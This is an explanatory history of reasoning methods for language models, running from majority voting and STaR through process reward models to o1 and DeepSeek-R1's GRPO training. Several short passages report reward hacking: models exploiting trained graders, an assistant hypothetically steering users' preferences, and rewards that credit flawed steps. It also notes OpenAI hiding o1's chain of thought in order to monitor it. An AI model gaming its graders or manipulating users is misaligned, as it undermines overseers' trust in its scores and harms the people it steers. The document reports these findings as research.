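The answer 25 wins with three votes, although the solutions that lead to it differ. In general, if the solutions end in answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the value that occurs most often among them.

Voting works only if correct solutions agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Suppose each solution has a 40% chance of being right. If no two wrong answers match, the right answer wins a vote of five whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time. If all the mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, the right answer needs three votes and wins only 32% of the time, so voting is less accurate than using a single solution.

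On GSM8K, mistakes evidently varied enough for majority voting to work. Sampling 40 solutions per problem raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, and most of the gain in such experiments came from the first 5 or 10 solutions. This is well above the 55% that OpenAI had reached with a trained verifier and a smaller model, and it required no training. Choosing the solution to which the model gave the highest probability helped much less. Answers were also more often right when more of the solutions agreed.

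Voting multiplies the amount of text the model has to generate, and it only works with answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It also doesn't check the reasoning behind those answers.

In a smaller experiment to test what the worked examples contribute, Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the example solutions with random ones, leaving only the final answers unchanged. One example then included the equation 7 + 6 = 5. The largest LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%, more than double its score when answering directly. The examples seem mainly to show the model what kind of reply to write, which fits the finding that a model doesn't need them.

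### Weaker results on reading and common sense

Critics soon tested whether the gains extended to reasoning about text. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) used three tasks with 250 test questions each. In the first, the model reads invented facts, such as that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, and says who hangs out with a student. In the second, it answers questions that require combining information from two paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs also present. In the third, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares direct answers with answers given after an explanation.

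| Model | Invented facts | Two paragraphs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 40.5% → 29.6% | 49.7% → 52.6% | 44.0% → 39.3% |
| GPT-3 | 49.5% → 47.1% | 49.1% → 54.1% | 43.3% → 40.4% |
| InstructGPT | 54.8% → 58.5% | 53.2% → 58.2% | 56.8% → 41.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0% → 86.9% | 77.7% → 82.4% | 69.1% → 75.6% |

Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between one choice of examples and another, but InstructGPT's 15-point drop on sentence pairs is larger. Only text-davinci-002 improved on all three tasks, and because OpenAI had not explained how it differed from InstructGPT, Ye and Durrett hesitated to draw scientific conclusions from its results. The main results of Kojima and colleagues and the GPT-3 results of Wei and colleagues also come from text-davinci-002, so the same caution applies to them. The gains in PaLM and LaMDA do not depend on that model.

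The explanations were often wrong. One InstructGPT explanation gave a manga series 64 chapters, a number that belonged to a different series in the text. Another gave two people's birth years correctly, as 1835 and 1808, but listed the person born in 1835 as older. On the invented facts, about 27% of InstructGPT's explanations contradicted the text, even though a good explanation only had to repeat two sentences from it.

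Solutions to maths problems looked more trustworthy. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in almost all of them. They pointed out that it is hard to reach the right number by accident, while a model can easily pick the right answer from a few options for a bad reason.

Lampinen and colleagues also studied explanations in prompts that spring, but Wei and colleagues cite their study as an example of work that puts the explanation after the answer. It is therefore closer to the reversed-order control than to a test of chain of thought.

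Voting could make up for some of the losses in accuracy that came with written explanations. On sentence pairs, Wang and colleagues found that PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% when it wrote one explanation, and 88.4% when it wrote 40 and the answer was chosen by vote. They did not report a score for a vote among direct answers, so the 88.4% comes from 40 attempts and the 85.8% from only one.

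Two years later, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, on which Ye and Durrett also worked, examined the same question on a much larger scale. The researchers ran their own experiments and collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Writing out steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

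The researchers also separated making a plan from carrying it out. They had models turn a maths problem into a short program, then either give the answer immediately, work through the program in steps or pass it to a Python interpreter. For many models and datasets, working through the program in steps accounted for more of the gain than having the program did, especially in maths, and the interpreter usually did best. This explains why step-by-step reasoning helps so little with a question like where on a river one can catch water in an upright cup, because there is nothing left to calculate once the model has thought of a waterfall.

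This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that an equation alone didn't help LaMDA, which suggested that steps also help a model understand the question. The models of 2024 may have been better at turning a problem into a plan, leaving execution as the main difficulty.

### When models write steps unasked

*To CoT or not to CoT?* noted that by 2024 ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default when given reasoning problems, so researchers had to ask for direct answers. To measure the benefit of the steps, the paper used instructions such as "immediately generate the answer" and checked that the answer came early. The reported gains, as high as 66.9 points on GSM8K, are therefore closer to what a model loses when told not to write steps than to what it gains when asked for them.

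Worked examples had also become less useful by 2024. In 2022, text-davinci-002 scored 8 points higher on GSM8K with eight worked examples than with "Let's think step by step". In the 2024 experiments, prompts with and without examples performed about equally well.

The researchers concluded that the field should move beyond prompting, for instance to models with more training in writing steps. OpenAI released its preview of o1 the same month. Most leading models of 2025 and 2026 are reasoning models, so they already work step by step without the prompt "Let's think step by step". Choosing how long they work is more useful, though even that can make little difference on saturated tests such as MATH. The prompt should matter more for models without training in writing steps. An application that requires a bare number to save time can still bring back the problem of 2022, especially if its users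 ask about maths.

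## Training on a model's own solutions and grading each step, 2022–2024

In March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought prompting paper, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a way to train a model on steps it had written itself. Over the next two years, several groups asked whether such training should reward only the final answer (an outcome reward) or each step leading to it (a process reward).

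### The STaR loop

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) starts with a large set of questions with answers and only about ten worked examples, then repeats a loop.

1. Put the worked examples before each question and have the model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and have it write a new rationale. If this one ends in the right answer, keep it and delete the hint.
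4. Fine-tune the original model on all the rationales kept in this round.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

One of the group's examples of a hint is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The model's rationale is that the answer should be a place for grocery items and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. With the hint deleted, the rationale reads as if the model had found the answer unaided. Without such retries, the training loop eventually stalls, because questions the model never solves add nothing to its training data.

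The group used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights, on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with bare answers | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompt with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. The group reported the best result of each run on the 1,221 development questions, which probably inflated STaR's score slightly, but not enough to explain its 12.5-point lead over GPT-J fine-tuned on answers. On GSM8K, the hints changed the score by only 0.6 points, or about eight problems.

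STaR also trained GPT-J to add numbers of one to five digits in the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues. At first GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums of all five lengths. GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no intermediate steps reached 76.3%.

The GSM8K score was lower than the 20.6% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached with a model of about the same size, which they fine-tuned on human solutions and gave a calculator. GPT-J could find acceptable solutions to only 28.7% of the training problems, even with hints, so it had much less to learn from. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition.

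### Correct answers and a reward of 0 or 1

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but it comes close to a standard form of reinforcement learning. Let x be a question, r a rationale and a the answer that the model gives. The reward R(a) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's expected reward on the question is then

> J = Σ p(r, a | x) × R(a)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write. A policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction that increases J most steeply. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so this direction is

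> ∇J = Σ p(r, a | x) × R(a) × ∇ log p(r, a | x)

The sum covers too many possible texts to compute directly, but an algorithm can estimate it by sampling solutions from the model and averaging R(a) × ∇ log p(r, a | x). Because wrong solutions have a reward of 0, only correct ones contribute to the average. Each contributes ∇ log p(r, a | x), the direction in which fine-tuning on that solution would move the weights, since fine-tuning raises the log-probability of its training text. Discarding the wrong solutions and fine-tuning on the rest therefore follows the same gradient.

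Zelikman and colleagues called STaR an approximation for two reasons. It takes the model's most probable solution to each question instead of sampling, and it makes many training updates on one batch of solutions, even though the model changes with each update. Taking the most probable solution also changes how much each question counts. In the exact gradient, a question the model solves one time in ten contributes about a tenth as many solutions as one it always solves, whereas in STaR without hints, each question contributes one solution or none.

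Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. Guessing among the five options in CommonsenseQA succeeds a fifth of the time, and some of STaR's rationales were circular. They consisted of a claim that the answer must have a certain property, followed by an unsupported claim that one option had it. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct solutions, correct answers with bad reasoning became more common, and the scratchpads for addition eventually degenerated into nonsense.

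STaR can also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline for repeated training, says that this approach often greatly worsens calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right.

STaR differed from later reasoning models mainly in scale and in how freely the model could explore. GPT-J, the model it trained, was small, made one unaided attempt at each question per round, and imitated the short rationales in its prompt. On GSM8K it usually took as many calculation steps as the human solution, and otherwise it usually took fewer. The training set-up did not encourage it to try a second method or check its work at length.

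### What training on answers does to the steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process rewards on GSM8K using a 70-billion-parameter model.

In one of their problems, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A model trained on final answers calculated correctly that he uses 6 a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. Because 12 is the right answer, an outcome reward gives this solution full credit.

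To catch such cases, the group measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human graders measured it by checking 200 solutions with correct answers per model. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the system chose one by majority vote or with a trained grader.

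| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Vote | 41.5% | No figure |
| Own solutions with right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

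Training on the model's own correct solutions (STaR without hints) produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions. It needed only a few tokens of human-supplied answer per question, while a human solution takes hundreds. But its correct answers contained faulty steps nearly twice as often. These trace error rates are uncertain because the graders often disagreed. The 19.8% rate for the model trained on its own solutions falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both graders saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one grader is enough. Still, the models trained on human solutions had lower trace error whichever way the system chose the solution.

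With a larger, better base model, the group used much the same algorithm as STaR and cut the final-answer error on GSM8K from 89% to 36.4% on single attempts. The group compared STaR's 89% with a lower figure, 23.5%, but that came from a vote among 96 solutions. The single-attempt improvement suggests that GPT-J's weakness accounted for most of STaR's poor score in maths.

### How a step grader ranks solutions

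To train a step grader, usually called a process reward model, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. They labelled every step before the mistake as correct and every step from the mistake onward as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. Given a problem and a partial solution, the grader estimates the probability that every step so far is correct.

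Suppose that the grader compares the flawed solution about Tyrion with a sound one. The scores below are invented.

| Step | Flawed solution | Sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 6 × 2 = 12 masks | 0.10, for "2 days in a day" | 0.96, for "in 2 days" |
| Final answer: 12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.95 |

A solution's score is commonly that of its weakest step, which gives the sound solution 0.95 and the other 0.10. In a majority vote, both count as votes for 12, and if 12 wins, the system may return either one. Uesato and colleagues combined grading with voting by adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, choosing the answer with the highest total, and returning the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

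An outcome grader is trained only on final-answer labels, yet Cobbe and colleagues' verifier sometimes detected faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that their own outcome grader's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer.

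They then used the graders to choose solutions for further training. When they started from a prompted model and used no human solutions, training on the solutions the outcome grader scored highest gave a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training on every solution with a correct final answer. When they started from a model trained on human solutions, the final-answer error was 12.7% with the outcome grader and 12.9% with the step grader, and the trace errors were 3.4% and 3.8%. On these problems, human step labels added little to what a grader could learn from final answers.

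Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold in other domains, where bad behaviour can lead to a good result more often than a wrong step leads to a correct answer in maths. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Feedback that judged each action without regard to its later effects would not reward such steering. Grade-school maths offers no opportunity for this behaviour, so their experiments did not test the argument.

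### 800,000 human labels and harder problems

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on the competition problems of MATH and found that step grading was clearly better. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, roughly 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues had, and released them as the dataset PRM800K. They also selected which solutions people should label, so that each label improved the grader more. Their system used the step grader to choose among many attempts at each problem and solved 78% of a representative sample of the MATH test problems.

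Two years earlier, the best model in the study by Hendrycks and colleagues, a version of GPT-2, had solved 6.9%. Most of that rise can't be due to the step labels, because the solutions came from GPT-4, a far stronger model, and the system could choose among many of them. The experiment also used the grader's scores only to choose a solution, not to train the model that wrote the solutions, so a user who asked that model for a single solution would have gained nothing.

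The results could differ from those on GSM8K because of the problems or the number of labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) favoured the first explanation, because GSM8K problems need fewer steps and so give an outcome grader fewer chances to miss a mistake. In their experiments with three generating models, the step grader led the outcome grader by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH.

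### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can solve, so Wang and colleagues labeled steps automatically. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model complete it several times and checked the final answers. The step's "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Its "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If three out of eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

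They compared the hard labels with their own judgement on 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step, the labels were right up to 86% of the time, but more completions made them less accurate, probably because a model sometimes recovers from a mistake. If it recovers in one completion out of ten, a wrong step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct with four completions (1 − 0.9⁴) and a 57% chance with eight.

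Automatic labels measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether it is true. The claim that there are "2 days in a day" would probably pass, since the solution already contains the correct total. Automatic labels therefore bring back some of the weakness of outcome rewards that step grading was meant to remove.

But they were good enough to train with. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on worked solutions and then compared three kinds of further training. The scores are for a single solution to each problem.

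| Further training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward at the end | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, a reward after each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Rewarding each step worked best, though its lead over a single reward was less than two standard errors on each test. A second model produced the same ranking, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Both kinds of reinforcement learning used a trained grader, so the table doesn't show how well the same algorithm would have done with a simple check of the final answer. The model could also write at most 512 tokens, the same limit Nye and colleagues had in 2021, which was too short for the long working that reasoning models produce.

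### Thoughts about ordinary text

STaR and its successors need questions with known answers. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this requirement by training Mistral-7B to generate hidden thoughts as it processes web pages. After every token of a page, the model generates several short thoughts, each between learned start and end markers. It then predicts the next few tokens of the page, and a small added network sets how much the thought influences the prediction.

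The page itself provides the reward. If p is the probability that the model gives to the words that really follow, after a particular thought, and p̄ is the average of that probability over all thoughts at the same place, then the reward is

> r = log p − log p̄

A thought that raises the probability to 0.4 where the average is 0.2 gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes such thoughts more likely. A below-average thought has a negative reward, but Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they ignored these. (GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1, also compares attempts with their group's average, but it learns from the poor ones too.)

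The model then answered test questions directly, without training on the tests. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, and longer thoughts brought larger gains. This is good evidence that a model can learn useful intermediate steps from text that contains no exercises. But 10.9% is far below the 77.9% that the same base model reached after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Quiet-STaR uses computation to generate a short, fixed-length thought after every token, including the many that are easy to predict. The reward also favours thoughts that help predict a web page, which may have little to do with solving a problem. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) reduces the computation by training the model in stages to use fewer thoughts and finally none, so that it returns to ordinary next-token prediction.

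### What became of step grading

In the best-known recipe of 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for the final answer and format, not for individual steps. DeepSeek reported that its attempts at step-level rewards had failed, although in 2023 it was reasonable to expect that models would learn to reason at length mainly from such rewards.

Wang and colleagues had already encountered some of these difficulties. Before reinforcement learning, choosing answers with their step grader gave 37.3% accuracy on the sample of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the grader gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. This last gap is about six problems and may be chance, but the group thought the grader was no longer good enough for the improved model. They also found that a small grader became less accurate as it chose among more solutions, and that it could do worse than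 a vote when it graded a much larger model's solutions. A grader therefore has to improve along with the model it trains, which requires new labels and more training.

According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found that existing step graders typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step did better. This makes collecting hundreds of thousands of labels less valuable, since a capable model can do much of the grading without them.

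Training against a grader creates a further risk, because the model learns whatever the grader scores highly. If a grader scores steps highly when they merely restate the problem, the model can earn reward by restating it repeatedly. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that step graders help a model learn which parts of a solution deserve credit, but says this risk makes them problematic as the main source of reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection and replaces the grader with a program that checks the form of each step. Such checks are harder to fool, but they only work where someone can specify in advance what a valid step looks like.

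Researchers have kept developing step graders for other uses. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains one for systems that look up documents while they answer, where each step must follow logically and agree with the retrieved text. The grader writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) grades the steps of laboratory protocols in biology. The final answer is a poor measure of quality in such work, and Uesato and colleagues had recommended process feedback for tasks that lack a reliable and complete measure of the outcome.

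## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The self-training methods of 2022 and 2023 mostly produced short solutions, which the models seldom went back to correct. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before replying. OpenAI published o1's scores but few details of the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and published a paper on how to train such a model.

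### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1's training method in a few sentences. Reinforcement learning trained the model to use its chain of thought more effectively. During training, it learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

Two charts plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students. In one, accuracy rises with the amount of reinforcement learning, and in the other, with the computation the model uses on each problem at test time. Both charts have logarithmic compute axes, so steady gains require multiplying the computation. For instance, if gaining ten points takes ten times as much computation, gaining the next ten takes ten times as much again.

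The main AIME results from 2024 are as follows.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model | 12% |
| o1, one solution per problem | 74% |
| o1, majority vote among 64 solutions | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 solutions according to a trained scorer | 93% |

The last two rows add older methods to the new model: the vote that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, and a trained scorer much like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. Voting alone could not have closed the gap. In the appendix to the announcement, GPT-4o scores 9.3% with one solution and 13.4% with a vote among 64. (The 12% in the main text matches neither figure, but the difference is small beside o1's lead.)

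The model that scored 74% was not yet available to the public. o1-preview, which OpenAI released that day, scored 44.6%. The gains also varied by subject. On MATH, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o scored 60.3%, while on the broad exam questions of MMLU they scored 90.8% and 88.0%. Human raters preferred o1-preview's replies to GPT-4o's in maths, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* had found a similar pattern for prompted chains of thought.

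OpenAI did not name the reinforcement learning algorithm it used to train o1, explain how it rewarded the model or give the model's size. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of problems such as manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make that text acceptable. It did not want to show users the raw text without such training. OpenAI said competitive advantage was also a reason for hiding it.

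*o1 a technical primer*, published on the Alignment Forum, argues that o1 searches for solutions within its own text, by trying one idea after another, and does not run a separate search program. On this account, reinforcement learning made the model better at this kind of search. The primer adds that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 works.

### From maths systems to o1

Three of the researchers described the development of o1 on Sequoia Capital's podcast, in the episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said that the work took years and that much of it failed. Lightman, whose group had published the step-grading results of 2023, had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models' maths. He and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems for this, but a model they later trained with the method that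 led to o1 beat all of them on the team's maths tests.

When Lightman read this model's chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write something like "Wait, this is wrong" and go back to look for a better approach. He had doubted he would ever see this from a model that only predicts one token after another. In 2020, a hobbyist had blamed GPT-3's failures on its inability to go back and revise. A model can't delete what it has written, but it can write a correction and base its answer on that.

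Brown had worked on poker programs, which improved a great deal when they had more time to compute. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably weaker than the best players if it had to move at once. But its search method did not work for poker, and Brown wanted something more general. The team discussed at length how to get a language model to backtrack. Eventually they let one work for longer as a baseline, and it began to backtrack and correct itself, though no one had designed it to.

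Brown also explained that the gains were largest in maths and science because solutions there are often hard to find but easy to check. More time to try possibilities helps with a Sudoku, for example, but thinking longer doesn't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. These are recollections by people promoting a new product, and they leave out what the method was and why the earlier systems fell short.

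OpenAI's published list of o1 contributors is firmer evidence of a link with the earlier research. The "foundational contributors" include Lightman; Cobbe and Kosaraju, who co-wrote the GSM8K paper; and Jason Wei, who had introduced chain-of-thought prompting at Google. Sutskever, also a foundational contributor, and Zaremba, listed among the leaders, had written *Learning to Execute* ten years earlier. David Dohan, who co-wrote the scratchpad paper, was a core contributor, and Jonathan Uesato, who had compared outcome and process rewards at DeepMind, worked on evaluating the model's risks. Several of the people who built o1 had therefore worked on the earlier experiments themselves, although the list doesn't show which of those ideas they used.

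### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in January 2025 and was later published in *Nature* in a revised, longer form. The first of the paper's two models, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. The second, R1, went through further training stages that made it more useful.

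R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training then repeated four steps.

1. **Prompt.** A fixed template presents the question and states that the assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part between its own pair of tags. It gives no advice on how to reason.
2. **Attempts.** The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, choosing its tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
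3. **Reward.** A program checks each attempt. It compares a maths answer with the known one, or runs code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight depends on whether the attempt uses the tags correctly.
4. **Update.** An algorithm makes the better attempts at each question more probable and the worse ones less so.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates of this kind, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536, whereas the scratchpads of 2021 were limited to 512 tokens. The questions came from maths, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether one is correct.

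Guo and colleagues did not use trained graders to score whole solutions or individual steps, because they had seen models exploit such graders during large-scale training.

### One group of four attempts

The update uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against the others at the same question. If the attempts earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the "advantage" of attempt i is

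> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose there are just four attempts and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
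|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 each |

The update raises the probability of the whole text of the first attempt and lowers that of the other three. It doesn't identify which steps were good, so a pointless detour in the first attempt would get the same credit as the key idea. Over many groups, useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so on average they become more probable. If all four attempts also use the tags correctly, the rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages stay the same.

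The formula gives rare successes more weight. In a group of 16 answers, a single right answer has an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight right answers has an advantage of 1. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group. Training therefore needs questions that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

The algorithm then limits how far each update can go. Let ρ be the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each attempt, the quantity to maximise is

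> min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With a positive advantage, there is nothing to gain from raising ρ above 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, determines how much that matters. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates, so over the whole run the model could move a long way from where it started.

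Unlike STaR, GRPO also learns from wrong attempts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training chatbots, trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply, which GRPO does not. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially difficult for long chains of thought, since the model may later contradict what it has already written. But GRPO doesn't seem essential. In their test on MATH with a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after they tuned one setting.

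### Longer answers and higher scores

During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The paper's January version gave 71.0% for a single attempt. On MATH, accuracy on the easiest problems soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

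Problems and solutions from older exams may have been in the pretraining data, so the revised paper includes results on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1 was trained. On average, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base model as R1, solved 3.3. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of R1's improvement over V3.

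R1-Zero's replies also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. Longer attempts were presumably right more often, so training made them more common. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth solely to the model's own adaptation, but the limit on length also mattered, since both length and accuracy jumped when they doubled it at step 8,200.

They also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", which became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and rose sharply after step 8,000, which the researchers describe as an "aha moment". However, the rise came at about the time of the longer limit, and they report no run without that change. In their printed example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it breaks off and writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag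 here." It then starts again by squaring both sides, as it had the first time, so a fresh attempt marked by these words does not necessarily bring a better idea.

The finished R1 writes more for harder problems, though it sometimes writes far too much for easy ones. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest, and solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a vote among 16 GPT-4o solutions used about 11,400 tokens, more than R1, and hardly improved its score. The two models differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that one long attempt, in which later work can build on earlier work, works better than many short ones.

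### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base model in four stages. The table shows how each stage affected performance on competition maths, instruction following (IF-Eval) and the quality of general replies (AlpacaEval 2.0).

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
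|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

For the first stage, DeepSeek took correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 tends to write "I" in its reasoning, where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no first-person pronoun. Guo and colleagues say the style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and warn that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

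In the second stage, an extra reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores.

The third stage resembles STaR. The model generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set.

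The last stage added trained graders for helpfulness and safety, because simple programs cannot grade open-ended writing such as poems. DeepSeek used these graders for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates. With longer training, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, a sign that it was exploiting the grader. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that the order of the stages matters for the same reason, with rewards from simple rules coming first, while reasoning skills are still fragile, and learned preferences added only once those skills are established.

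The finished R1 roughly matched o1, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 against o1's 79.2%. But it did worse than R1-Zero on some tests. It scored 78.8% on a Chinese maths olympiad, down from R1-Zero's 88.1%, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, down from 75.8%. The extra stages made the model easier to use but somewhat worse at reasoning.

Including worked examples in the prompt, the method that popularized chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, consistently lowered R1's scores. DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem without examples.

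### Copying the steps into smaller models

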